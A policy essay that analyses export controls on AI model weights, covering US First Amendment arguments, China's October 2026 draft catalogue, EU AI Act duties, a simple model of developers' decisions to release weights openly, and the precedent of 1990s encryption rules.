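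Another argument is that a developer is like an editor when it selects training data, sets objectives and designs safeguards (Bartholdi, 2026, *AI + 1A*). The Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects editorial control. Bartholdi adds that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source.

Bartholdi's argument is mainly about what models produce, so it is stronger against a law dictating their answers than against a control on copying their weights. Under 4E091, developers could still train a model as they liked, and anyone could still read its answers through an app. A ban on publishing weights would be more of a problem if no company offered the model as a service, because the public might then lose access to its answers.

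#### The case that they are functional data

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights serve mainly as instructions for machines. A cryptographer can read Bernstein's program and object to a line of it, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of numbers, and the engineers who trained the model could not have predicted most of them.

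Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. For example, a chatbot might name Paul as the best Beatle even though its user and everyone at the company that built it disagree. The article does not claim that every AI law would be constitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

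Weights could still be speech even though people cannot read them. An electronic book is also stored as numbers that nobody reads directly, and it is plainly speech. But a device turns the book's numbers back into words the author chose, whereas a model uses its weights to generate sentences that nobody has written. Publishing weights also has some scientific value, because researchers can learn about a model by analyzing its weights with software.

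Under the Third Circuit's test, the result might depend on why a developer publishes. A university group that releases a small model so that others can check its findings resembles Bernstein's cryptographers, while a company that publishes a model mainly so that customers can run it looks more like a manufacturer. This is awkward for export controls because both would be posting the same kind of file, which other people could use for any purpose.

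The functional argument seems stronger for powerful models released as products, because people want to run them. Even if courts treated those weights as speech, *Corley* suggests that a narrow restriction aimed at a dangerous capability could survive. The First Amendment may therefore make a broad ban on open weights risky for the government without requiring it to exempt every release.

### Licensing with speech protections

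In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before the courts decide. A court that later ruled that weights are speech would then be less likely to strike down the whole system.

The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, and that to stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. That court must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* majority faulted the encryption rules for lacking safeguards of this kind.

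For weights, this might mean that a developer tells BIS it intends to publish a model and BIS has 30 days to object. If BIS objects, it must persuade a judge that the release would be dangerous. If it misses the deadline, the developer may publish. By contrast, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the June 2026 directive to Anthropic as a secret letter issued without warning, though the directive restricted access to closed models, not publication.

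It is hard to decide what should happen when the government misses a licensing deadline. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* offers aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety rules as templates for licensing AI models. A drug company generally cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, so delay keeps the product off the market. Under *Freedman*, delay favors the speaker, which is sensible for films. With AI models, however, a missed deadline could lead to the permanent release of a model that helps people make weapons.

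A longer review period would reduce this risk, but it would look more like the open-ended delays that troubled the *Bernstein* majority. A compromise might be to require a license only for models above a high capability threshold, so that BIS would have few to review and could finish quickly. The speech protections would then burden the government less, and most developers could publish as freely as they do now.

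### Where export controls can still act

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But Khawam argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Several points in the current rules could serve as chokepoints.

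Before a model is released, BIS could still require a license to send its weights to a foreign partner. Under the present text of section 734.7, BIS could not stop the developer from posting the same weights publicly, but it could add a paragraph to that section like the one for gun files. The new paragraph would face a First Amendment challenge, and the government would have a better chance of winning if the paragraph covered only models with specific dangerous capabilities.

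BIS can also control the hardware. Large models need many advanced chips to train and powerful equipment to run, and the chips are physical goods that cannot be downloaded. BIS took this approach in its November 2026 rule. Controlling hardware raises fewer free-speech problems because restricting chip shipments does not prohibit publication.

Hardware controls work less well for small models. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device, so using one may not require controlled chips. A developer abroad can also adapt a small model with much less computing power than it took to train a large one.

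The EAR already restricts work by US persons for foreign weapons programs, which is another possible chokepoint. This restriction could stop an American company from adapting an open model for a foreign missile program, but the program's own engineers could still download the model and try to adapt it themselves.

Restricting access to hosted models is a less certain option. According to Khawam, Anthropic responded to the June 2026 directive by disabling the two models for everyone, because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats it as unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export at all. Even if it is, foreign users who lose access to a hosted model can turn to an open one, so this control would be most useful for capabilities that no published model yet has.

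## Notification, registration and ceilings as conditions of an exemption

A government can exempt open releases from its export controls on certain conditions. It can require developers to report where a file is posted, to register a release in advance, or to apply for a license that officials nearly always grant. It can also set a ceiling above which models lose some or all of the exemption. The United States has required little of people who publish encryption code, and its 2025 rule set no conditions for publishing weights. China proposed stricter terms in October 2026, and the European Union has had a ceiling since 2025.

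### What a notice is worth

The US encryption notice is the lightest of these conditions. It requires only an email with the code's internet address or a copy of the code, and officials cannot object to the notice. A government cryptographer can use the email to start studying the program at once.

Officials would learn much less from a similar notice for weights. They would have to run and test the model, which takes powerful equipment and specialists in subjects such as cyberattacks or virology. By the time they finished, thousands of people might have downloaded the file. Officials would also usually know about the model already, because companies advertise their models.

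To be useful for weights, a notice would have to arrive earlier or contain more information, such as safety test results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly imposed a similar requirement, telling companies to report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's exclusion for published weights gave the agency no information from developers, so it might have learned of a powerful new model only when the public did.

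### China's draft of October 16, 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

The announcement itself gives no thresholds for AI models, because they are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) went through the annex item by item and found that the draft restricts a model that meets any one of these criteria:

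- at least 10²⁶ training operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Rong (2026) gives the same criteria in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* and confirms that meeting one of them is enough. By contrast, Saillofest (2026) reported in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* that the draft left the threshold to be set in the final version. The two more detailed readings of the annex are probably right.

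The draft covers some models because of their training data. It prohibits exports of models that companies train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service. Chinese law uses this term for data that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. Models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data" would need a license, whatever their size. The draft also prohibits exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restricts exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities.

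#### Open releases

The draft treats weights that are already public differently from weights that a developer is about to publish. The controls would not cover technology that has entered the public domain "through open source, published academic papers, or other means," as translated in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A new open release of a restricted model would need a license, which the ministry would grant automatically.

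In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that automatic licensing would let companies export more or less as soon as they apply. Ordinary applications are much slower. China's regulations on technology exports give officials 30 working days for a first decision and up to 15 more to approve the signed contract.

Rong works out what this would mean for particular models, though the ministry has not named any. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it could not use the exclusion for public technology, but the published versions of the other two could. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but its top-ten ranking would make it restricted if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

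Unlike the US rules, China's draft therefore exempts only the later circulation of a file, which is all that the argument about recall supports. The first posting would still need a license. The ministry promises to grant licenses generously, but it could refuse or delay one for a particular model if its policy changed. BIS has no comparable power over public postings under its current rules.

Automatic licensing would not help with every model. Companies cannot get a license for prohibited technology, so a laboratory that used core data to train a model for a commercial service presumably could not publish the weights.

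#### Access through online services

According to the spokesperson, the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling foreigners access to restricted models through APIs, apps, websites and subscription software. They would need a license to install such a model on a foreign customer's servers. If they put it on their own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, they could get a license automatically.

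BIS made nearly the same distinction in 2025. Oddly, the Chinese version would also leave "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device outside the controls, even though a model on a phone in Jakarta has left China. The ministry may have reasoned that a model small enough to run on a phone reveals little.

#### Registration

The licensing rules are only proposals, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on October 16. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register on a ministry website before they export any technology in the draft. The requirement also covers exports they had already begun. Companies must judge for themselves whether it applies. The ministry says it wants to learn the demand for these exports and prevent risks.

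Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Rong connects the rules to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

The list does not mention open releases, but an open source license permits use by anyone, including people abroad. The form suits such a release poorly because it has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected price, and a developer that posts free weights on a public website has no particular recipient or destination to report. The ministry would learn more from the entries on the technology and its uses.

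Two companies seem to have completed the process within a week. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is an account affiliated with state media and defends the policy. The evidence for MiniMax is better because, according to Token Runner, the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some models. These cases suggest that registration is quick for well-known companies with lawyers, but they provide little evidence of how a small laboratory would fare or what the ministry would do if a registered model worried it.

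When Token Runner checked on October 28, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. The comment period closed on November 15. The registration requirement has no expiry date and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

#### Whether Beijing is turning against open weights

The draft is milder than some options China had considered. In July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published after the draft appeared, calls the draft a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

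China has good reasons not to block open releases entirely. The Jamestown Foundation argues that they partly make up for US controls on advanced chips, because developers around the world improve the models. Before the draft, Tech Policy Press also doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since officials already tightly control the domestic internet.

Fear of cyberattacks is a more likely motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen such attacks. If a Chinese company wanted to publish a model with similar abilities, that would be the first serious test of automatic licensing.

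### The European ceiling

The EU's AI Act is not an export control. It applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so an American or Chinese developer that offers weights to Europeans has to follow it too. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have had to do the following:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
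- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) waives the first two duties for open models if the license allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers of open models still need the copyright policy and the summary, so even a modest model is subject to more conditions in Europe than under American rules.

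The EU also defines openness more strictly than the EAR define publication. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license does not qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 4, which has a limit of 700 million users, therefore seems not to qualify, although the weights probably count as published under the EAR. The two tests have different purposes, since BIS asks whether the public can already get a file, while the EU rewards developers for letting others build freely on their work.

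The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when a model has taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 53(2) does not exempt developers of systemic-risk models from documentation requirements. Whether their models are open or closed, these developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For open weights, protection from theft matters mainly before release.

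The EU can learn about a model much earlier than BIS would have. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may come months before a release.

The developer does not need the Commission's approval to publish. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing an open model does not remove the copies people already have, so the EU's rules for such models must have most of their effect before release.

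### Three ceilings, three results

The American, Chinese and European thresholds apply to different models, partly because many recent models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Only the parameters in use count toward N in the formula 6ND, so a sparse model can be very large and still take relatively few operations to train.

The table shows three invented models, none of them in the global top ten or trained on sensitive Chinese data.

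| Model | Training operations | China's draft | EU ceiling of 10²⁵ | Closed-model threshold in 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all in use; 15 trillion word fragments | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Not restricted | Above | Below |
| 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion in use; 30 trillion word fragments | 9 × 10²⁴ | Restricted, by parameters | Just below | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, all in use; 20 trillion word fragments | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Restricted, by operations | Above | Above, but exempt if published |

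China would restrict only the second model, although it took a quarter as many operations to train as the first. Parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can do, but anyone who has the file can check it. Officials need the developer's records or a good estimate to check the number of training operations.

China's ranking criterion comes closest to measuring a model's ability, but it is the hardest to apply to an open release because many public rankings include a model only after people can use it. A developer may have to guess the model's rank to decide whether the release needs a license. BIS's unnamed benchmarks created a similar problem in 2025.

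### What each condition tells the government

| Condition | What the government learns | When | Whether it can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for published weights, 2025 | Nothing from the developer | Never | No |
| US encryption notice | Where the code is, or a copy of it | By the time of release | No |
| China's interim registration | The parties, destination, technology, use and price | Before release | The announcement includes no approval step |
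| China's proposed automatic license | That a restricted model is about to become public | Before release | Yes, though it promises approval |
| EU duties above the ceiling | That a model has crossed the threshold, and later any serious incidents | Sometimes months before release | It can require a withdrawal, which does not reach existing copies |
| Approval after testing | What the model can do | Before release | Yes |

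China's registration and the EU's notification requirements both give officials time to act, but someone still has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

### The case for testing before release

The case for testing models before release starts from the difficulty of recalling weights once they are published. CFG, a European think tank, adds a concern about safeguards. It argues that openness usually makes ordinary software more secure because outsiders find its flaws, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove its safety features with minimal effort. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter supporting open models, concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks." The concession carries some weight because Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run such models.

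A test before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. It suggests tiers of release, so a developer whose model fails the test for full publication could still share it more narrowly.

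Testing a model also takes much less computing power than training one. Yuyuan Tantian points out that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, while evaluators can assess its risks without training it again. It concludes that many research institutes and governments could do this work, not just the leading companies.

A useful test of open weights has to cover what people could do with the model after changing it. Evaluators would need to train away its safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure how much the model helps with tasks such as writing malicious code. Finding that it helps little would be reassuring but not conclusive, because attackers will have years to work on the same weights and may have better tools.

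### The case that approval ends open development

Opponents of approval requirements argue that open development depends on people being able to share their work without asking permission. Microsoft's version of the same letter (2026) describes open-weight models as ones anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. If every modified version needed approval, a student who adapted a model to a minority language might wait months to share it. Volunteers also lack compliance staff, and developers cannot guarantee how others will use their weights.

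Developers have objected even to rules that had no approval step. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It covered open models, and many of their supporters feared developers would be held responsible for versions that others had altered. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. According to Just Security, the backlash was one reason BIS left open weights out of its 2025 rule.

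The history of encryption supports a narrower version of this objection. The 1996 licensing system nearly stopped people from publishing code online, but the notice requirement that replaced it did not. China's automatic license could be much like that requirement if it stays automatic.

A waiting period is also easier for some developers than for others. Open source programmers who update their code daily could not stop for a review each time, but a company that spends months training a very large model can schedule 30 days of testing before it publishes the weights. Its own engineers will probably be testing the model during that time anyway. A high ceiling would limit the wait to companies like this.

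The ceiling would also need an allowance for adapted models. In 2025, BIS set its allowance at 25 percent of its corresponding threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. The Chinese criteria, as Token Runner and Rong describe them, contain no such allowance. Read literally, they would require a university in Shanghai to get a license before posting a version of Qwen3.8-Max that it had adapted for chemistry, even though anyone abroad can download the original.

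Any fixed ceiling also becomes less accurate as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could eventually be more dangerous than one that needed 10²⁶ in 2025. Lowering the ceiling would cover that model along with many harmless ones. To avoid covering the harmless ones, a government would need a short test of dangerous abilities that developers could run themselves to decide which models required full testing.

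## Why an exemption might reward open release

If a government controls closed models but not published ones, a developer can escape the control by publishing. Some developers might therefore release models that they would otherwise have kept closed. How many would do so depends on how much the control burdens them and what they would lose by giving the weights away.

### The decision

Let C be the value to a developer of keeping a model closed if there were no export control, L the expected cost of the control if the model stays closed, and O the value of releasing the weights openly. Without a control, the developer publishes if O is greater than C. With a control that exempts published weights, it publishes if O is greater than C − L. The control and its exemption therefore lead to an extra release only when

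C − L < O < C.

A developer would have published even without the exemption if O is above C, and will keep the model closed and bear the cost L if O is below C − L.

O can be large even though the weights are free. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes a familiar strategy in which a company makes one product cheap to increase demand for another that it sells. Linux is free, but companies have built phones and cloud services on it. A company that rents out computers could similarly give away a model and charge for the machines that run it. But publication lets competitors sell services based on the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

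Suppose four companies each have a model with a C of $1 billion, but would gain different amounts from releasing it openly.

| Value of open release (O) | No control | L is $40 million | L is $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 million | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| $980 million | Stays closed | Publishes | Publishes |
| $700 million | Stays closed | Stays closed | Publishes |
| $300 million | Stays closed | Stays closed | Stays closed |

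The small L changes the decision only for a company that was already close to publishing, while the large L is enough to outweigh a $300 million loss from giving the model away.

A company that already intends to publish its source code or model weights needs no incentive, but an export control without an exemption could stop it from doing so. An exemption can therefore matter for open development even if it never persuades anyone to publish.

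### What determines the cost of a control

L depends mainly on three quantities: the share of the model's value that requires sending weights abroad (s), the chance that the government refuses a license (r), and the fraction of that business the developer loses to delay if the government approves (d). Leaving aside paperwork, this gives

L = C × s × [r + (1 − r) × d].

Suppose C is $1 billion, the chance of refusal is 75 percent, and delay costs a fifth of the approved business. The expression in brackets is then 0.8, so L is $40 million if 5 percent of the model's value depends on sending weights abroad and $400 million if half of it does.

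Even a very strict licensing policy costs a developer little if few of its sales require a license, because s multiplies everything else. In the first case, L would rise only from $40 million to $50 million if licenses were certain to be refused. To recover that money by publishing, the company would have to give up exclusive control of a model worth $1 billion.

A developer may also have a cheaper option than giving up the business. It might serve foreign customers from computers in its own country, or train its next model with slightly fewer operations than the threshold. L cannot be more than the cost of the cheapest lawful option.

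A developer that expects an export control to be short-lived has good reason to wait, even if publishing looks slightly better today, because publication can't be undone. A company that published a model in February 2025 to escape 4E091 would have permanently given up exclusive access to it, then learned in May that BIS would not enforce the rule.

### Model weights under 4E091

For most American developers of closed models, s was probably small. They sold access through apps and APIs, which 4E091 did not control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security assessed that developers closely held the weights of the most advanced closed models.

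BIS recognized that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. License Exception AIA allowed this in most countries if the data center was secure enough. According to Jenner & Block, the standards covered cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chain independence. An American developer's remaining costs were therefore mostly the expense of meeting these standards and the lost business from customers, such as an Indian bank, that insisted on running the model on their own servers.

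The newsletter From the New World considered the burden much heavier, arguing that the rule severely limited American companies' ability to run and adapt models in countries such as Israel and Portugal, where they needed feedback from local users to compete with Chinese companies. On this view, s should include future business that a company can win only by working closely with local customers.

But part of that burden came from the rule's limits on advanced chips, which applied whether or not a model was open. An American company could not have obtained more chips for a data center in Lisbon by publishing its weights, so that part of the burden does not belong in L. The chip limits might even have reduced O, since some foreigners would have lacked the equipment to run a large open model.

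L could have been much higher for a developer based outside the United States and the 18 listed destinations. For example, a company in Abu Dhabi that had trained a covered model on American-designed chips would have needed a license even to copy the weights to its own data center in Kenya, and BIS would probably have refused it. If many of the company's customers were governments that required local servers, publishing the weights might have been its best option. BIS wanted to supervise some foreign companies' access to advanced AI, and those companies probably had the strongest incentive to publish.

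### Encryption

In the 1990s, encryption vendors' programs had to run on the customer's computer, so almost every foreign sale was an export of the product itself. Vendors could not avoid export controls by serving customers remotely.

Suppose a vendor had a product worth $100 million in 1999, with half of that value coming from foreign sales that needed a license. If there was a 50% chance of refusal, and delay would cost the vendor a fifth of the foreign sales if they were approved, the expected loss from the license requirement, L, was $30 million. This would have been a strong incentive to publish the source code, except that publishing it online also required a license.

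In January 2000, BIS exempted public source code but also let the same vendor sell its closed product to private customers in most countries after a review of up to 30 days. If the product stayed on the market for three years, the wait took up less than 3 percent of that time, and L fell to about $1.4 million. Companies that wanted to sell to foreign governments still had an incentive to publish their source code, because the easier route for closed products generally did not cover those sales.

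By 2025, vendors had further alternatives to publishing their source code. According to the control list, some companies could remove their mass-market encryption software from the main encryption controls by classifying it themselves. A company with a consumer product would be unlikely to give away its source code just to avoid that step.

| Developer | Share of business that requires a transfer | Chance of refusal | Could it avoid the license by publishing? |
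|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption vendor, 1999 | High | Substantial | No |
| Encryption vendor, late 2000 | High | Low for private customers | Yes |
| American AI developer under 4E091 | Low | High for customers based outside the listed destinations | Yes |
| AI developer in Abu Dhabi under 4E091 | Possibly high | High | Yes |

Only the developer in Abu Dhabi combines a potentially large L with a way to avoid it by publishing.

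### Why the best models are the hardest to open

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyze a similar decision. In their model, a developer chooses how open to make a general-purpose AI system on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator charges a penalty p if the system is less open than a threshold θ. A second company then adapts the system for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The developer keeps its system fully closed if

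p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here α₀ is the system's performance before the second company adapts it, and α₁ is its performance afterward, which also equals the total revenue. The developer's share of revenue from a closed system is δ, the reputation it gains from openness is ε, and the cost of running the system for users is c. The right side is the developer's net loss from opening the system as far as the threshold. The developer loses revenue and pays to prepare the release, but gains reputation and saves on computing because users run the system themselves. This net loss corresponds to C − O and the penalty corresponds to L, so the condition is the same as before.

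In one example, Qiu and colleagues set ε to 0.15 and c to 0.01. If the companies would also split the revenue equally, the second company does not improve the system, and θ is 0.25, the penalty must exceed about 34 percent of total revenue before the developer opens its system even that far. A small export cost would fall far short of that amount.

The required penalty also grows with performance, because a developer can earn more by selling access to a better system. Qiu and colleagues warn that developers of excellent systems may treat penalties as a business expense and stay closed. In that case, the regulation leaves the companies worse off without making anything more open. If both the penalty and the threshold are too high, the developer may not release its system at all.

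An exemption in a rule like 4E091 may do little to encourage open releases. The rule covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, whose owners probably had the most to lose by publishing. Developers of smaller models might have been easier to persuade, but they did not need a license and so gained nothing from the exemption.

### Waiting for a rival to publish

Qiu and colleagues consider only one developer of general-purpose systems. Under 4E091, one developer's decision could change another's costs, because a strong enough open release raised the threshold for everyone's closed models. A company could therefore benefit from a rival's release while keeping its own weights closed.

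Suppose two companies each have a C of $1 billion, an L of $400 million and an O of $700 million. If either publishes, the other's closed model no longer needs a license. The table shows what one company gets.

| | Rival stays closed | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays closed | $600 million | $1,000 million |
| Company publishes | $700 million | $700 million |

Each company would rather publish its model than remain under the export control, but would much rather have the other company publish. If q is the chance that someone else releases a good enough model, staying closed is worth C − (1 − q)L. With these numbers, a company should stay closed if q is above 25 percent.

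If both companies must choose at the same time, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to publish with a probability of 25 percent, which leaves a 56 percent chance that neither publishes. With five such companies, the chance that nobody publishes rises to 70 percent, since each has more rivals to rely on. The moving threshold therefore weakens the incentive that the exemption for published weights creates.

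The release could also come from a Chinese company with its own commercial reasons for publishing. American developers might then wait for a release that 4E091 had not encouraged.

The calculation leaves out competition, however. A rival's free model might take customers from the closed one. If that reduced C by more than $300 million, staying closed would leave the company with less than the $700 million it could have had by publishing first.

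### Publishing one model to free another

A company might also try to raise the threshold. The crudest plan would be to train a mediocre model with a huge number of operations, publish it, and then export a much better closed model trained with fewer operations.

The text of Note 2 did not let a company raise the threshold by training an open model inefficiently, because the threshold depended on the operations needed to match the model with published methods, not on those its developer had used. If a company used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that others could match with 8 × 10²⁵, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶.

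A company with secret, highly efficient methods had a better chance. Suppose its methods needed only a third as many operations as the best published ones. If it published a leading model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the matching number would be 3 × 10²⁶. It could then train a second model with almost 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it closed, and export it without a license under 4E091. A competitor using published methods would need almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations to match the second model. BIS provided that the matching number should not fall as methods improved, so the company could apparently reveal its methods later without losing the benefit.

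But it could not simply announce its own matching number, and officials who had meant Note 2 for weaker closed models would have had good reason to resist.

Developers could also have exploited benchmarks, because they can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. Such a model could have raised the threshold while being worth little to its owner, which is close to the aim of the crude plan.

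Note 1 also gave a company a simpler option, which was to apply the allowance for derived models to its own model by publishing a basic version and selling a closed version with limited further training. If this raised O from $700 million to $850 million, the company would still stay closed with an L of $40 million, but it would have an even stronger reason to publish with an L of $400 million.

Publishing an old model could also help a company that had trained a new model largely on the old one's unpublished output, because the company then no longer had to count the old model's training. If the old model was worth $150 million closed and $100 million open, publishing it cost the company $50 million. That would be worthwhile if it saved $400 million on the new model, but not if it saved $40 million.

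None of these strategies would have appealed to an American company with a small L. Raising the threshold would also have helped the company's rivals, which could then have exported their own closed models more freely.

### Flaw or purpose

Critics of the exemption say it defeats the control. A rule that stops a company from sending weights to one bank in India, but lets it publish them for everyone, seems to reward the more dangerous choice.

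This criticism combines two objections. One is that published models fall outside the control, which is true however small the incentive is. The other is that the rule causes additional releases, which is a serious concern only if L is large enough to change developers' decisions.

Some defenders of the exemption welcome the additional open releases it might encourage. From the New World attacked almost everything in the AI Diffusion Rule but praised the exemption, arguing that poorer countries need models that are available, cheap and easy to adapt. Microsoft argues that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one leading model. Neither argument shows that an exemption from export controls is an effective way to get more open models.

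BIS did not say in 2025 that its exemption was meant to encourage open release. That is a more plausible motive for the White House's decision in August 2026 to leave open models out of a voluntary security review, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration wanted American companies to build more open models to compete with China's. But a voluntary review is probably only a small burden on closed developers, so avoiding it is a weak reason to publish model weights.

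People also disagree about whether more open releases would help the industry. Stout reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks open models discourage investment in the most advanced models. In the decision model, this means each release lowers C for other developers. Stout replies that companies can still charge for better models, and that if customers prefer free ones, that is ordinary competition. This reply is less convincing if the free models were built by copying the abilities of expensive ones, because the company that paid for the research may then not recover its costs.

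The exemption in 4E091 probably gave American developers little incentive to publish their model weights. They could keep selling foreigners access to their models, and those with the best models had the most to lose by publishing.

A control on remote access could cost a company much more than a control on sending weights abroad. Suppose foreign users accounted for 40 percent of a $1 billion model's value and the government cut all of them off, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic briefly did for two models. The loss, L, would be $400 million, ten times the figure for a company that needed to send weights abroad for only 5 percent of its business. If published weights stayed exempt from such a control, a company could have a strong reason to publish a model that the government considered too dangerous for foreigners to use.

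## What developers did under the exemptions

After 2000, several open source projects moved encryption code into their main releases, and Debian cited the new US rules as the reason in its announcement. Most of this code was already public on servers outside the United States. There is much less evidence that either exemption led a company to publish something it would otherwise have kept secret.

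### Debian's move to a US server

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers around the world assemble from other people's programs. Its main server was in the United States, so until 2002 the project kept most of its encryption software on a separate server abroad, known as "non-US". Users had to download from two places, and companies selling Debian on CDs found it harder to offer a complete set.

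Sam Hartman, a Debian developer, wrote a white paper on merging the two archives, and an export lawyer answered its questions one by one. Thomsen (2001), *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive*, contains their exchange. Hartman argued that an operating system without well-integrated encryption was unlikely to be competitive, so Debian had its own reasons to merge the archives. The export rules had been an obstacle.

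By then, the rules had been relaxed for more than a year. The delay was partly due to fear that they would tighten again. In March 2001, a developer on a Debian mailing list opposed the move because nothing indicated that the new Bush administration supported the policy. Hartman asked whether Debian would have to destroy software or CDs if the rules changed. Thomsen replied that controls had been loosening for a decade, but could not say what the project might lose.

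Debian's legal requirements were light. It had to send one notice for its existing archive and one for each new program with encryption, but none for updates. It could automate the notices, although the National Security Agency's copy had to be on paper. Thomsen also suggested blocking downloads from embargoed countries, although BIS did not require this of people who published open source code.

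On March 23, 2002, Towns (2002) announced in *Cryptographic software in main archive* that three widely used encryption packages had moved to Debian's main archive. Debian's system now emailed BIS about each new package before making it public, and sent the paper copies in weekly batches. Towns attributed the change to the US decision of January 2000 and said Debian had hesitated because the regulations were "a twisty morass".

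The exemption changed where Debian could distribute the software and made contributing easier for Americans. Thomsen had warned that US law applied to people in the United States even when they posted code to the foreign server. But the three packages were already open source before the move, so the exemption did not lead to the release of any closed code.

### The Linux kernel, Apache and Mozilla

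Other projects had also worked around the controls by leaving encryption out or having foreigners write it. According to the same message on the Debian list, OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN still refused encryption work by US citizens in 2001, more than a year after the rule changed.

| Project | Encryption under the old rules | After January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Mostly on a server outside the United States | In the main archive from March 2002 |
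| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system | A separate add-on maintained abroad | A general encryption framework in the main source code from late 2002 |
| Apache web server | A separate module for secure connections, written in Europe | The module included in Apache 2.0, released in 2002 |
| Mozilla browser | Removed from the source code that Netscape published in 1998 | Source code of the security libraries released in 2000 |

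Mozilla is the only project in the table that gained code a company had kept closed. Netscape decided to open its browser's source code two years before the exemption existed, but it removed the encryption code because publishing it online would have been an export. It could release that code only after the rule changed.

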